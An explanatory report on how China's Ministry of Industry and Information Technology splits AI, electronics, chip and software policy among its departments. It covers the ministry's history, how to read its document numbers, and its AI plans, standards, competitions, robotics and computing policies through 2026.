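# How China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology divides AI, electronics and software policy among its departments

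## How the ministry is divided and how to tell which department leads

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT; 工业和信息化部, usually shortened to 工信部) is the Chinese cabinet ministry for industry, telecommunications, electronics and software. It writes industrial plans and technical standards, supervises the telecommunications market and manages the radio spectrum, and it has written plans for AI since at least 2017. Like other Chinese ministries, it is divided into departments (司) and bureaus (局), each with its own head and remit. Three departments share most of the work on AI, chips and software. The Science and Technology Department (科技司) has issued the main AI plans. The Electronic Information Department (电子信息司) handles electronics manufacturing, including chips, and the Information Technology Development Department (信息技术发展司) handles software and the use of information technology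 in industry.

MIIT often publishes a policy without saying which department drafted it. Anyone who wants to approach the right office or guess where a policy will go next has to infer the department from the ministry's organisation and small marks on the documents.

### A ministry assembled in 2008

MIIT opened on 29 June 2008, as part of that year's reorganisation of the Chinese government. The State Council, China's cabinet, formed it from four older bodies: the Ministry of Information Industry; the State Council's office for informatization (信息化, the spread of information technology through the economy and government); the commission that ran the defence industry, apart from its nuclear power work; and the parts of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, that managed industry. Tanaka (2008), in *工業・情報化部の発足*, counted 24 internal departments, with 599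 staff due to start by the end of July. Eight departments dealt with the information industry and informatization, including a new one for software services. The rest of manufacturing was divided more broadly, with one department each for raw materials, equipment and consumer goods and none for any single industry.

The legal basis for this layout is the staffing and functions decision (三定规定), the central document that fixes a ministry's duties, internal departments and number of posts. The State Council approved a batch of these decisions four days before MIIT opened, following the rule that each matter should have one responsible body, or one lead body where several had to share it. The rule concerned the division of work between government bodies, and MIIT's own departments overlap much more than it would allow.

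### From the minister down to the division

Below the minister, each vice-minister supervises a group of departments. A director-general (司长) runs each department, which consists of divisions (处). The divisions can be specialised. In May 2019, for example, the software department had a division for merging informatization with industry, and its deputy head, Feng Wei, presented the year's work on the industrial internet (networks and software platforms that connect factory machines, data and firms) at a national conference that *China Electronics News* (2019) covered.

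The vice-ministers' portfolios show which departments answer to the same person. The US-China Business Council's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)* (2020) includes a chart, accurate to December of that year, that places both the Science and Technology Department and the Electronic Information Department under Vice-Minister Wang Zhijun. Xin Guobin had equipment manufacturing, and Liu Liehong had the departments for telecommunications networks. The chart doesn't assign the Information Technology Development Department to anyone, which may just be an omission. Of the five vice-ministers with departments on the chart, only Xin was still in post in autumn 2026, so the chart helps explain how the system works but is not a reliable guide to who supervises each department today.

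MIIT had no minister at the start of December 2026. Li Lecheng became its party secretary in February 2025 and its minister that April. The Communist Party then made him party secretary of Anhui province, as Phoenix's *李乐成任安徽省委书记（图/简历）* (2026) reported on 23 September 2026. On 6 November, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, removed him as minister. The one-line decision, which Quanzhou's news site reprinted from the state news agency Xinhua in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会决定免职的名单* (2026), names no successor.

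Vice-Minister Ke Jixin appears to be acting as the ministry's head. On 30 October, a week before Li's formal removal, Ke led the ministry's party-group and staff meetings, according to Phoenix's *工业和信息化部传达学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神* (2026). Ke also chaired a ministry-wide disciplinary meeting on 27 November, according to MIIT's *工业和信息化部召开警示教育会* (2026). Seniority does not explain the choice, since three names come before Ke's in the September list of ministry leaders in Sina Tech's *余晓晖出任工信部副部长* (2026). Ke's title in the Phoenix and MIIT notices is only vice-minister and party-group member, so "acting head" is an inference.

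The newest vice-minister is Yu Xiaohui, whose appointment the State Council announced on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). MIIT's *全国信息通信监管工作座谈会在合肥召开* (2026) reports that Yu addressed the annual meeting of telecommunications regulators in Hefei on 26 November, which suggests that Yu's portfolio now includes the network departments. A new minister could reassign the vice-ministers' portfolios, but formally moving duties from one department to another is a bigger step because the staffing and functions decision fixes them.

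### What each department is charged with

MIIT's 2022 budget lists fifteen duties for the ministry as a whole, none of which mentions AI (MIIT, 2022). One duty covers plans, policies and standards for high-technology industries, including pharmaceuticals, new materials, aerospace and the information industry. The same duty includes promoting software and information services.

The ministry divides that work among its departments. According to the US-China Business Council's English summaries, which paraphrase the official Chinese, the Science and Technology Department handles "policies and standards for biotechnology, new materials, aerospace, and the information industry" and coordinates technology research and national special projects. The Electronic Information Department "manages the electronic information product manufacturing industry" and helps with the domestic production of microelectronics.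 The Information Technology Development Department "guides software industry development", sets technical standards and manages the development of information security technology.

These duties overlap. The Science and Technology Department writes policy and standards for the information industry, which includes the electronics and software that the other two departments manage. A large language model is software, it runs on chips, and the ministry wants standards for it, so all three departments could claim it based on the wording of their duties. None of the three summaries mentions AI, so the reader has to look at what each department has issued to tell which one leads on it.

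Four other departments touch AI:

- The High-Tech Department (高新技术司) coordinates major technology projects and has a division for future industries, the Chinese policy term for technologies still short of mass production.
- The Equipment Industry I Department (装备工业一司) oversees the manufacture of machinery, cars and rail equipment, and industrial robots come under machinery.
- The Information and Communications Development Department (信息通信发展司) coordinates the building of telecommunications networks and the internet, and with them computing centres.
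- The Information and Communications Administration (信息通信管理局) supervises telecommunications services and manages domain names and internet addresses.

The third of these is easy to confuse with the Information Technology Development Department. Their Chinese names differ by two characters, 通信 (communications) and 技术 (technology), and English translations vary, so checking the Chinese name is safer.

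### How the boundaries have moved

The central authorities amend the staffing and functions decision by separate notices. Notices from 2015 onwards moved the general promotion of informatization and the coordination of network information security from MIIT to the office now known as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to the same MIIT budget, the ministry kept responsibility for the internet industry, the telecommunications networks and the security of industrial control systems.

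The software department kept "informatization" in its name for some years after that. In May 2019 it was still the Informatization and Software Services Department (信息化和软件服务业司, or 信软司 for short), headed by Xie Shaofeng, according to *推动信息化和软件服务业改革创新 支撑制造强国和网络强国建设* (Zhang, 2019), a report from the conference where Xie spoke. By December 2020 Xie was head of the Information Technology Development Department. Software was still the core duty, which, along with Xie's position, suggests that the department was renamed rather than newly created. Its work in 2019 already went well beyond software in the narrow sense, with officials reporting on big data, cloud computing, blockchain, industrial information security and industrial internet platforms. Searching under both names helps when tracing a policy back past 2020.

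The 2023 overhaul of China's science and technology agencies brought a larger change, moving several responsibilities from the Ministry of Science and Technology to MIIT. The most visible result is the High-Tech Department. At the science ministry, its divisions covered broad fields: energy and transport, information technology, advanced manufacturing, materials, and modern services with aerospace. China Policy's *industry ministry sets up high-tech department for future industries*, which draws on a report by the Chinese portal NetEase, lists six divisions at MIIT: general work, major project coordination, industrial innovation capability, future industries, and two for critical technologies. So the department no longer has a division for information technology, and its divisions are now organized by stages and priorities instead of fields.

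The same reform also gave new duties to two older MIIT departments. The Planning Department (规划司) took over the national high-tech zones, and the Science and Technology Department took on technology markets and the firms and organisations that broker technology between researchers and industry. As a result, the Science and Technology Department and the High-Tech Department both have names and duties that involve new technology. Judging by the organisation chart alone, humanoid robots, a standard example of a future industry, seem to belong to the High-Tech Department, but this needs to be checked against the documents.

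### Reading a document number

The quickest way to tell which department handled a formal MIIT document is by its document number (发文字号), in which one or two characters usually indicate the department. The ministry's first three-year AI plan, *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (2017), is numbered 工信部科〔2017〕315号. The number breaks down as follows.

1. 工信部 is the issuer, here the ministry itself.
2. 科 is the handling department, from the first character of 科技司, the Science and Technology Department.
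3. 〔2017〕 is the year of the number.
4. 315号 is the serial number within that year.

The second step is an inference, because the plan's text doesn't name any department and 科 could in principle stand for something else. But no other MIIT department has a name beginning with that character, so this reading is very likely correct.

The number 工信厅信管〔2025〕76号 belongs to an action plan for combining AI with the industrial internet. It opens with 工信厅, which means that the General Office (办公厅), the ministry's secretariat, issued the plan, though it may not have written any of it. Next comes the handling department, 信管, which is short for 信息通信管理局, the Information and Communications Administration. The administration also put its name to the official explanation of the plan in *China Electronics News*'s *深化AI与工业互联网融合应用 一体推进新型工业化* (2026), which is stronger evidence of its role than the abbreviation.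 The newspaper printed the explanation on 13 January 2026 and described the plan as recent, but the plan's number is from 2025, so a search by year of publication can miss such a document.

Other characters follow the pattern. An inspection list from the General Office, MIIT's *工业和信息化部办公厅关于印发随机抽查事项清单（2019 年版）的通知* (2019), has 政 in the same position, which fits the Policy and Law Department (政策法规司). The codes that matter most for electronics, software and equipment are these:

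| Characters | Department | A document that carries them |
|---|---|---|
| 电子 | Electronic Information | The 2023–2024 growth plan for electronics manufacturing |
| 信发 | Information Technology Development | The 2020 guidance on industrial big data |
| 通装 | Equipment Industry I | The "Robot Plus" plan of January 2023 on the use of robots |

These readings rest on the abbreviation and the subject of the document, which is weaker evidence than a signature. The least obvious reading is that 信发 stands for the software department, since it could equally be short for the Information and Communications Development Department. The software department is more likely because Li Guanyu, then one of its deputy heads, listed guidance on industrial big data among its next tasks at the 2019 conference, according to *China Electronics News*, and the guidance that followed bears 信发. The electronics and robot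 plans also have the character 联 after 工信部, which marks a document that MIIT issued jointly with other ministries and is not part of the department's code.

### Where the number misleads

The five-year plan for the software industry that MIIT published in 2021 is numbered 工信部规〔2021〕180号. By the method above, 规 indicates the Planning Department, but the head of the software department presented the plan to the press. The number probably contains 规 because the Planning Department is responsible for the ministry's development strategies and would therefore handle a five-year plan on any subject. In such cases, the number identifies the department that processed the document but is a poor guide to which department will carry out the policy.

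A document number also identifies only one department, even if several contributed. The 2017 AI plan set targets for neural-network chips, industrial robots and 5G networks, which all fall within other departments' fields. The character 科 in its number is evidence that the Science and Technology Department led, but other departments may still have contributed.

Other clues help to check the reading, and some work even when a text has no number. One is the section of MIIT's website where the text appears. The General Office issued MIIT's *2025 Annual List of High Technology Achievement Industrialization Pilot Projects* (2026) in January 2026, and its name doesn't show which department led the work. But the web address contains "jgsj/gxjss", the initials of the Chinese for "departments and bureaus" and "High-Tech Department". News items on the site also have a source line, and the one above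 the report on the Hefei meeting begins with the Information and Communications Administration.

Calls for applications and drafts open for comment normally end with a contact office and telephone number. These details are probably the best clue to who runs a scheme from day to day, because applicants have to be able to reach the people in charge.

The speaker at a briefing can also indicate which department leads, though a second source may be needed to identify the speaker's department. When Qiao Yueshan described a decade of growth in electronics manufacturing in September 2022, Xinhua's *China's electronic information manufacturing industry maintains expansion* (2022) identified Qiao only as an official of the ministry. The 2020 chart lists Qiao as head of the Electronic Information Department. Because officials move, a chart nearly two years old is weak evidence by itself, but here the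 subject of the briefing matches the department. Where the clues conflict, as they do for the software plan, it makes sense to use the document's number to tell who processed it, and the contact office or the speaker to tell who will run the policy.

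## The Science and Technology Department: AI plans, large models and humanoid robots

The Science and Technology Department was working on AI several years before large language models became a policy subject. In December 2017, MIIT issued its first three-year AI plan, which turned the State Council's July 2017 national AI strategy into targets for 2020. The character 科 in the plan's number suggests that the department was responsible for it, and the release notice, included in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), confirms this by carrying the department's name.

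The plan treated AI mainly as a range of products. By 2020, Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96%, translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85%, and medical imaging systems were to detect more than 95% of certain common diseases. The plan also covered connected cars, drones, service robots and smart home devices. No department responsible for a single industry could have managed all of these products alone.

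The Science and Technology Department already had tools that worked across industries. In its account of 2020, printed by China Electronics News (2021), it reported approving 1,580 industry standards, accrediting 24 key laboratories and setting up four manufacturing innovation centres. It also ran what were then three AI pilot zones, in Shanghai's Pudong district, Jinan–Qingdao and Shenzhen, where local governments try out new products and adjust their rules to allow them. The department named bringing companies, universities and research institutes together as one of its strengths. This is probably why AI stayed with it, although no document gives the reason.

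### The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions

The department's most important recent AI policy is MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), dated 25 December 2025 and published on 7 January 2026. In Chinese government usage, "opinions" (意见) set goals and tasks for officials to carry out. MIIT issued these with seven other bodies:

- the Cyberspace Administration
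- the National Development and Reform Commission
- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Commerce
- the commission that supervises central state-owned companies
- the market regulator
- the National Data Administration

The opinions don't name a drafting department, but MIIT published them in the Science and Technology Department's section of its website, which has "kjs" in its address. Given this and the department's record on AI, it very likely led the drafting. Other departments probably helped with the detailed appendix, which covers industries from steel and cars to pharmaceuticals.

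The main targets for 2027 are:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, along with specialised models for every sector
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications in wide use
- 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", chosen as examples for other companies

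The main text gives no criteria for "deep" use or a "high-level" agent, so the ministry has a lot of room to decide whether it has met those targets.

MIIT mostly wants large models that work in factories. They have to respond in real time and meet industrial standards of reliability and safety. Developers are to combine them with small models for narrow tasks and make lighter versions that are easier to deploy. In a steel plant, for example, models would predict product quality, trace defects and adjust production as conditions change. The opinions also call for a public platform offering models and tools, and for a benchmark system with regularly published rankings. To reduce hallucinations, developers are to improve knowledge bases, correct errors in training text and label synthetic content.

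Much of the support would come from local governments, which the opinions encourage to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" to companies. The department's influence comes mainly from standards, competitions and funding priorities, and none of these measures amounts to a licensing system for models.

### Standards for AI

The department's role in AI policy is best documented in standards. On 18 January 2024, MIIT published a draft guide to the AI standards that China should write, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), and took comments until the end of that month. The Science and Technology Department is named as the draft's author. Its targets were at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

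The final version of MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024 edition) appeared on 2 July. By then the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Standardization Administration had joined MIIT as issuers. The three numerical targets above were almost unchanged, but the final version dropped a goal for 60% of standards work to concern shared key technologies and applications.

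The biggest change was to manufacturing. In the draft, "smart manufacturing" was one of thirteen fields of application, alongside areas such as education and tourism. The final guide gave industry its own part, covering the stages of production from design to marketing, as well as raw materials, consumer goods and equipment. Large models had their own heading in both versions, with planned standards for training, inference, deployment and the evaluation of generated content.

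In October 2026, Vice-Minister Yu Xiaohui said that MIIT would speed up the release of the 2026 edition, so the 2024 edition was still current then. The final 2024 guide doesn't name a department, but the Science and Technology Department wrote the draft, so it very probably led the final version too. It will likely lead the next edition as well.

The ministry also has a committee for writing AI standards, known as MIIT/TC01. MIIT's plan for setting up the committee placed its secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's telecommunications research academy. Its scope includes terminology, datasets, hardware, large models and their use in companies, and safety and ethics. The plan gives priority to standards that industry needs urgently, with large models at the centre. The committee's members come from companies, universities, research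 institutes and industry associations.

China already had a national AI standards subcommittee, SC42, with its secretariat at the China Electronic Standardization Institute, before this committee, MIIT/TC01, was created in 2024. The two now compete, according to *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions assign work to both committees but do not specify which should lead.

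SESEC reported that MIIT/TC01 held its second full meeting of 2025 on 31 December, with more than 500 participants. The committee's chairman is Zheng Zhiming, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The founding plan doesn't name the MIIT department that supervises the committee, but it is probably the Science and Technology Department, because standards are one of that department's core duties.

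### How the open competition works

In an open competition (揭榜挂帅), the ministry publishes technical tasks and selects applicants to solve them. The department says it was the first to try this in AI, and its account of 2020 counts 137 selected organisations and another 66 with potential. The 2025 round began with MIIT's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) and had five steps:

1. On 5 November 2025, the General Office published tasks in four areas: the foundations of the AI industry, AI in manufacturing, intelligent products and equipment, and shared technical support.
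2. Applicants had until 20 November to register and submit their material. A company or research institute could apply with up to four partners and lead no more than three projects.
3. Provincial authorities and central state-owned groups confirmed their nominations by 30 November. The normal limit was 50 projects for a province and five for a central group.
4. MIIT then selects a shortlist and publishes it. Those on the list have up to two years to finish their task.
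5. An outside organisation tests the results, and MIIT chooses the winners from among them.

An ordinary company therefore first needs a nomination from its local government to reach the ministry. Beijing, Shanghai, Shandong, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan could each nominate 20 extra projects because they had offered support measures. The deadline was only 15 days after the notice, which probably favoured applicants who already had a project under way.

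In the main text of the notice, the ministry promises no money of its own but asks provinces to help the selected organisations with funding, places to test their products and wider adoption. The contact details are two telephone numbers with no office named, but the document number contains 科, which points to the Science and Technology Department. The application system is on CAICT's web domain, so the academy probably does much of the practical work.

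The competition became much broader in 2026, when the offices of seven ministries issued a joint call with 24 topics in six areas: future industries, equipment, information technology, communications, AI and consumer goods. The Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology's *广东省工业和信息化厅关于做好2026年工业和信息化领域创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2026) gives the call's number as 工信厅联科函〔2026〕363号. The number still contains 科, so the Science and Technology Department seems to coordinate the whole competition, even for topics that other departments know better.

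### Ethics reviews and the limits of the department's authority

The department also appears to have led the rules for ethics reviews of AI research and development. MIIT published a draft on behalf of eleven bodies in August 2025, again under the department's section of the website. The trial version followed in April 2026. The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions had told officials to put the measures into practice even before the trial version came out.

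Under MIIT's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), an organisation whose AI work may pose ethical risks sets up a review committee or hires an outside service centre. The project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment that covers misuse, and a written commitment to follow the rules. A normal review needs at least five committee members at the meeting and a decision within 30 days, though two members are enough for low-risk work. The reviewers check whether the system is biased, whether users can control it, and whether there are records for tracing who is responsible when something goes wrong.

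Three types of project need a second review by experts whom the authorities convene:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to mobilise public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

The draft allows projects to skip the second review where another registration or approval system already requires ethical compliance. It lists generative AI services as one such area. Companies register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration, not the Science and Technology Department, so a developer that follows MIIT's standards and enters its competition may still need to deal with another regulator before launching a product.

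The draft puts the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of guiding science and technology ethics nationwide, and makes MIIT, together with other bodies, responsible for AI ethics.

### Linking models with data

It is harder to establish who drafted the 2026 "model-data resonance" (模数共振) scheme, which MIIT runs jointly with the National Data Administration. Better industrial data are meant to produce better models, and using those models should show which data are still missing. Securities Times' *两部门发文实施2026年“模数共振”行动* (2026) reported in late April that the scheme covers 20 industries or fields, including steel, petrochemicals and non-ferrous metals. Participants are to organise each industry's data into shared datasets, identify useful applications, and build specialised models and agents. The two bodies also plan to test model performance and will choose cities with strong AI industries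 and plenty of data as centres for the work. They want this cycle of improving data and models to be basically in place by the end of 2026.

The report does not name the department that drafted this scheme. The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions had already announced an initiative with the same name as the scheme, which suggests that the Science and Technology Department drafted it. But the software department has worked on industrial data for years and could have drafted it alone or jointly.

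In its October 2026 figures on the wider programme, MIIT counted 18 AI pilot zones, nearly 200 standards for key AI technologies that industry had developed with its encouragement, and a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. It had also held almost 30 events to match AI suppliers with industrial customers, involving more than 5,000 companies.

These are the ministry's own figures, and they mostly measure activity. The standards figure is well above the 2024 guide's target of 50, but they may not be comparable because the guide counts only national and industry standards. On 15 October, MIIT released a catalogue of more than 1,000 valuable AI applications in 20 fields. The catalogue doesn't show that the target of 500 applications in wide use has been met, because it includes projects still in technical development. CAICT's vice-president, Wei Liang, said that nearly half of AI applications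 remained at the pilot stage.

### Humanoid robots and industrial robots

MIIT divides robotics between at least two departments. The Science and Technology Department seems to handle humanoid robots along with AI, while the Equipment Industry I Department handles industrial robots along with machinery.

In guidance published in late 2023, MIIT called for China to have a basic innovation system for humanoid robots, mass production and two or three globally influential companies by 2025, and a secure supply chain by 2027. Advances in large models and other AI were to guide development, building on existing robot technology. This wording helps explain why humanoids would go to the department in charge of AI, but it doesn't prove that they did. Xinhua's *China eyes innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025* (2023) also names only the ministry as the issuer.

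Better evidence came from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xinhua's *China advances toward scaled commercialization of humanoid robots* (2025) reports that Du Guangda, a deputy director of the Science and Technology Department, said there that humanoid robots were moving into practical industrial use and towards mass production. This isn't conclusive, because an official may speak about another department's subject, but it fits the Science and Technology Department's other work. By the end of 2025, China had more than 140 makers of complete humanoid robots and 330 products, according to MIIT figures that Li Lecheng, then minister, gave in March 2026.

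The ministry created a separate standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) on 26 December 2025. Its chairman is Xie Shaofeng, MIIT's chief engineer and a former head of the software department. Liang Jing of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, which hosts the secretariat, runs the committee day to day. SESEC counted 76 members, more than half of them from companies, and all of those companies are Chinese-owned. The vice-chairmen include the founders of two robot makers, Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot.

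The committee released its first overall plan for standards in February 2026 and chose 52 standards to write urgently, including some on safety and data. By the summer it was working on a safety framework covering a robot's whole life, from development and training to retirement, an official of the secretariat told Yang (2026). Xie's post and the host of the secretariat don't show which department supervises the committee. The Science and Technology Department is again the most likely, because it is responsible for standards.

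The evidence that the Equipment Industry I Department handles industrial robots is clearer. In the same 2021 issue of China Electronics News, the department reported that annual output of industrial robots was still growing by more than 20%, and said it would issue the five-year plan for the robot industry. The document number of the 2023 "Robot Plus" plan also points to the department. MIIT issued that plan with 16 other bodies, including the ministries for education, health and agriculture. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) based a call for leading robot companies and examples of robots at work on the plan, covering fields such as farming, construction and elderly care.

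The boundary between the departments also depends on the type of policy. The Equipment Industry I Department covers smart manufacturing and was preparing the five-year plan for it in 2021. But MIIT's standards guide for the field, *国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2024版）* (2025), has 科 in its document number, which points to the Science and Technology Department. So a maker of industrial robots would normally look to Equipment Industry I for industrial policy, but may find the Science and Technology Department handling the standards.

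The High-Tech Department could in theory claim humanoid robots through its future industries division, but there is no sign so far that it has taken them over. In one notice whose document number carries the department's characters, 高新, MIIT invited local authorities, companies and research organisations to join trials for turning the results of state-funded research into products, with a focus on advanced manufacturing and new materials. Future industries were one of the six areas of the 2026 open competition, but the document number on that call still pointed to the Science and Technology Department. The High-Tech Department may well have helped to choose the topics, but the available evidence suggests that humanoid robots remain with the Science and Technology Department.

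## The Electronic Information Department: chips and computing hardware

The Electronic Information Department is responsible for the industry that makes integrated circuits (chips), other components, computers, phones, televisions and displays. It also promotes wider use of electronic technology, according to the US-China Business Council. The industry's most important products for AI are the chips and servers that models run on.

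The department works mainly through plans, some of which cover a single branch of the industry. *基础电子元器件产业发展行动计划（2021—2023年）* (2021), for example, set a sales target of 2.1 trillion yuan for electronic components by 2023. MIIT's *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025) is the current plan for the whole industry. It covers 2025 and 2026 and draws on several other tools. Special projects under the National Key R&D Program fund research on chips and advanced computing. New standards are to grade how intelligent AI phones, computers and other devices are. For solar manufacturers, which Chinese policy counts as part of the electronics industry, MIIT has set industry conditions and publishes lists of the companies that meet them. Electronics companies that qualify as high-tech enterprises also get tax relief.

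### The 2025–2026 growth plan

MIIT drew up the growth plan with the State Administration for Market Regulation and published it on 4 September 2025. The text doesn't name a drafting department, but the Electronic Information Department very probably led the work. The document number of the previous plan, for 2023–2024, suggests this. The new plan also provides for quarterly inspection tours, and MIIT reported that officials from the department led a fourth-quarter visit to Nanning and Haikou in November 2026.

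The main targets are:

- average growth of about 7% in the value added by larger makers of computers, communications equipment and other electronics
- average revenue growth of more than 5% a year for the wider industry, including batteries, solar panels and components
- five provinces with electronics revenue above 1 trillion yuan each by 2026
- a server industry worth more than 400 billion yuan by 2026
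- first place among China's 41 industrial categories in revenue and share of exports

The last target is mostly about maintaining an existing position, since MIIT said in September 2026 that the industry had ranked first for 13 years in a row.

The plan's slogan for import substitution is "domestic goods for domestic use" (国货国用). Officials are to give more support to key companies and fill gaps in the supply chain. Priorities include central processors, AI servers and industrial control equipment. Officials are also to assess how mature the supply chains are for servers, printers, memory and networks, and to set up early warnings of disruption. The plan sets no target for the share of chips or servers that should be Chinese, so progress on substitution is harder to measure than revenue growth.

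Exports get just as much attention. MIIT wants companies to sell through a wider range of trade channels and banks to offer more export credit insurance. Officials are to write investment guides to individual countries and help exporters sell more at home when they face trade barriers abroad.

These two aims can conflict. The same plan promises foreign-owned companies equal treatment in government procurement and encourages them to open production lines and research centres in China. But equal treatment may do little for a foreign server maker if its customers are under pressure to buy Chinese. The plan could reconcile the two aims by counting what foreign companies produce in China as domestic, but it doesn't define "domestic goods".

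Chip exports have since grown quickly. In the first half of 2026, their value in yuan was 88.7% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *上半年我国集成电路出口额同比增长88.7%* (2026). MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, linked the growth in exports of chips and several other products to strong world demand for AI and green technology. The figure measures value, so higher prices may explain part of the rise, and it is weak evidence that the plan worked.

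The growth plan runs out at the end of 2026. In September 2026, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission issued its successor, a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing. They expect that by 2030 the industry's larger companies will have combined revenue above 30 trillion yuan and spend 3.5% of it on research and development. The plan covers the whole chain of chip production and the materials, specialised equipment and measuring instruments that chipmakers need. Xinhua's summary also mentions RISC-V, an open design standard for processors, and measures against the price wars and overcapacity that Chinese officials call "involution" (内卷).

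### Digital upgrading of electronics factories

A separate plan deals with how electronics factories work. MIIT issued it in 2025 with the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Data Administration. It has 18 tasks, and by 2027 MIIT wants:

- more than 85% of key processes at larger electronics companies under numerical control, meaning that programmed instructions run the machines
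- at least 100 digital solutions for typical situations in the industry
- a pool of at least 100 specialised service providers

By 2030, the industry is also to have a largely complete database and a fuller set of rules for handling its data.

The plan gives no starting figure for the 85% target, so it is hard to judge how demanding the target is. Yang Xudong, head of the China Electronic Standardization Institute, wrote that 60% of electronics manufacturers had already reached at least the second level of a national scale for smart manufacturing by the end of 2024, 12 percentage points above the average for all manufacturers.

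An appendix describes 15 typical situations, 11 of them inside electronics companies. In one, production settings tend to drift, which makes the share of usable products vary. The appendix proposes collecting data on each batch, training a model to predict the best settings and adjusting the process while it runs. The plan also encourages leading companies to adapt general-purpose large models to electronics, which overlaps with the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions.

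The plan doesn't name a drafting department either. The Electronic Information Department is the most likely author because the plan covers its industry and the growth plan requires officials to carry out this one. The Information Technology Development Department may have contributed, since one of the plan's main subjects is the use of information technology in factories.

### The chip investment fund

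The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is the state's main vehicle for investing in chip companies. MIIT and the Ministry of Finance have overseen it jointly since its launch in 2014.

The department appears to have little formal connection to the Big Fund. In the growth plan, MIIT lists the fund with two other state funds, one for upgrading manufacturing and one for smaller companies. Officials are to use all three to attract investors who will back small technology companies early and wait a long time for returns. This gives the department a reason to bring companies and the fund together, but no power to approve an investment.

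The Electronic Information Department is also linked to the fund through Ding Wenwu, who headed the department before becoming the fund's first general manager. His move suggests close contact between the two, at least in the fund's early years, but it doesn't show that the department influences the fund's decisions today.

### Who is responsible for a training chip

AI training chips are an example of shared responsibility. They matter to AI policy because developers need many of them to train a large model, but they are also a product of the electronics industry.

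The first task in the 2025 open competition, which the Science and Technology Department appears to run, is to develop such a chip. Under MIIT's task list, applicants have to work on the design of the chip's core, fit the design to the available production processes and develop advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon in one unit. By 2027, the chip should:

- reach at least 90% of the half-precision computing performance of internationally advanced training chips
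- work with the mainstream software frameworks and more than 90% of large models
- support training in low precision and in a mixture of number formats

Half precision means that the chip stores each number in 16 bits, a common format in AI training. MIIT doesn't name the chip used as the baseline for the 90% target, or say whether the comparison is with chips on sale in 2025 or in 2027. The year could make a large difference if foreign designs keep improving.

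The target also covers only part of what makes a training chip useful. A chip with fast arithmetic can still sit idle waiting for data from memory or other chips. Applicants are supposed to increase memory bandwidth and capacity, but the task sets no figures for either. The task also has no target for price or production volume, so a chip could pass the test before anyone can make it in large numbers.

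A chipmaker needs materials, production equipment and memory, as well as server makers willing to use its product. These all come under electronics policy, so most of the work of turning a successful design into an industry falls to the Electronic Information Department. The growth plan includes tests of how well AI chips and large models work together. It also supports software frameworks that run on different types of chip, which would make it easier for customers to switch from a foreign supplier.

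The department may also have helped write the task. The list's 54 entries cover subjects as varied as steelmaking, clothing design, radio monitoring and braille displays, and the Science and Technology Department is unlikely to have the expertise to write them all alone. This is an inference, since the list doesn't credit any department. For a chip company, the Science and Technology Department is the contact for questions about the competition, and the Electronic Information Department is the better contact for supply chains and production.

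### Where hardware ends and computing centres begin

The competition also includes tasks on running hardware, such as an energy management system for AI computing centres and a platform that can schedule work across at least five centres. The Information and Communications Development Department is mainly responsible for day-to-day policy on computing centres and the networks between them.

The clearest evidence is a set of opinions on "AI + information and communications" for 2026–2028. The notice from MIIT (2026), dated 3 June, is numbered 工信部通信〔2026〕121号. The Information and Communications Development Department signed the official explanation that MIIT published in *China Electronics News*, so its role is unusually certain, even though 通信 (communications) could refer to either of the ministry's two main communications departments. If the Development Department's documents carry 通信, the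 code 信发 more probably belongs to the software department.

The opinions contain 17 tasks (Guo, 2026, *“人工智能+信息通信”创新发展部署17项任务*). Some concern the use of AI to run telecommunications networks, which are to reach an early stage of "high-level" autonomy by 2028. Others concern the infrastructure for AI. Computing centres are to form three tiers: national hubs, regional centres and small sites at the edge of the network, close to users. Faster links, at 400 or 800 gigabits per second, are to form the backbone between them. By 2028, at least 75% of the urban area the target covers should be able to reach computing power with a delay of one millisecond.

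The notice is addressed to provincial communications administrations as well as the local industry authorities that carry out the growth plan. A company that wants to build a computing centre may therefore deal with a different local office from one that makes servers.

Even so, the boundary with hardware is blurred. MIIT's June opinions also cover research on optical chips, high-speed switching chips and devices that package optical and electronic parts together. The September growth plan for electronics manufacturing supports the same kind of packaging, and both documents include AI phones and computers. The communications department has an interest in these products because they connect to its networks, but the companies that make them still belong to the Electronic Information Department's industry.

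MIIT announced further measures on computing in July 2026. It plans to consider energy supply when guiding where AI computing clusters are located, and to publish a guide to computing standards, including standards for market pricing. It also wants to improve connections between processors and between computing centres, and to make computing cheaper for small companies.

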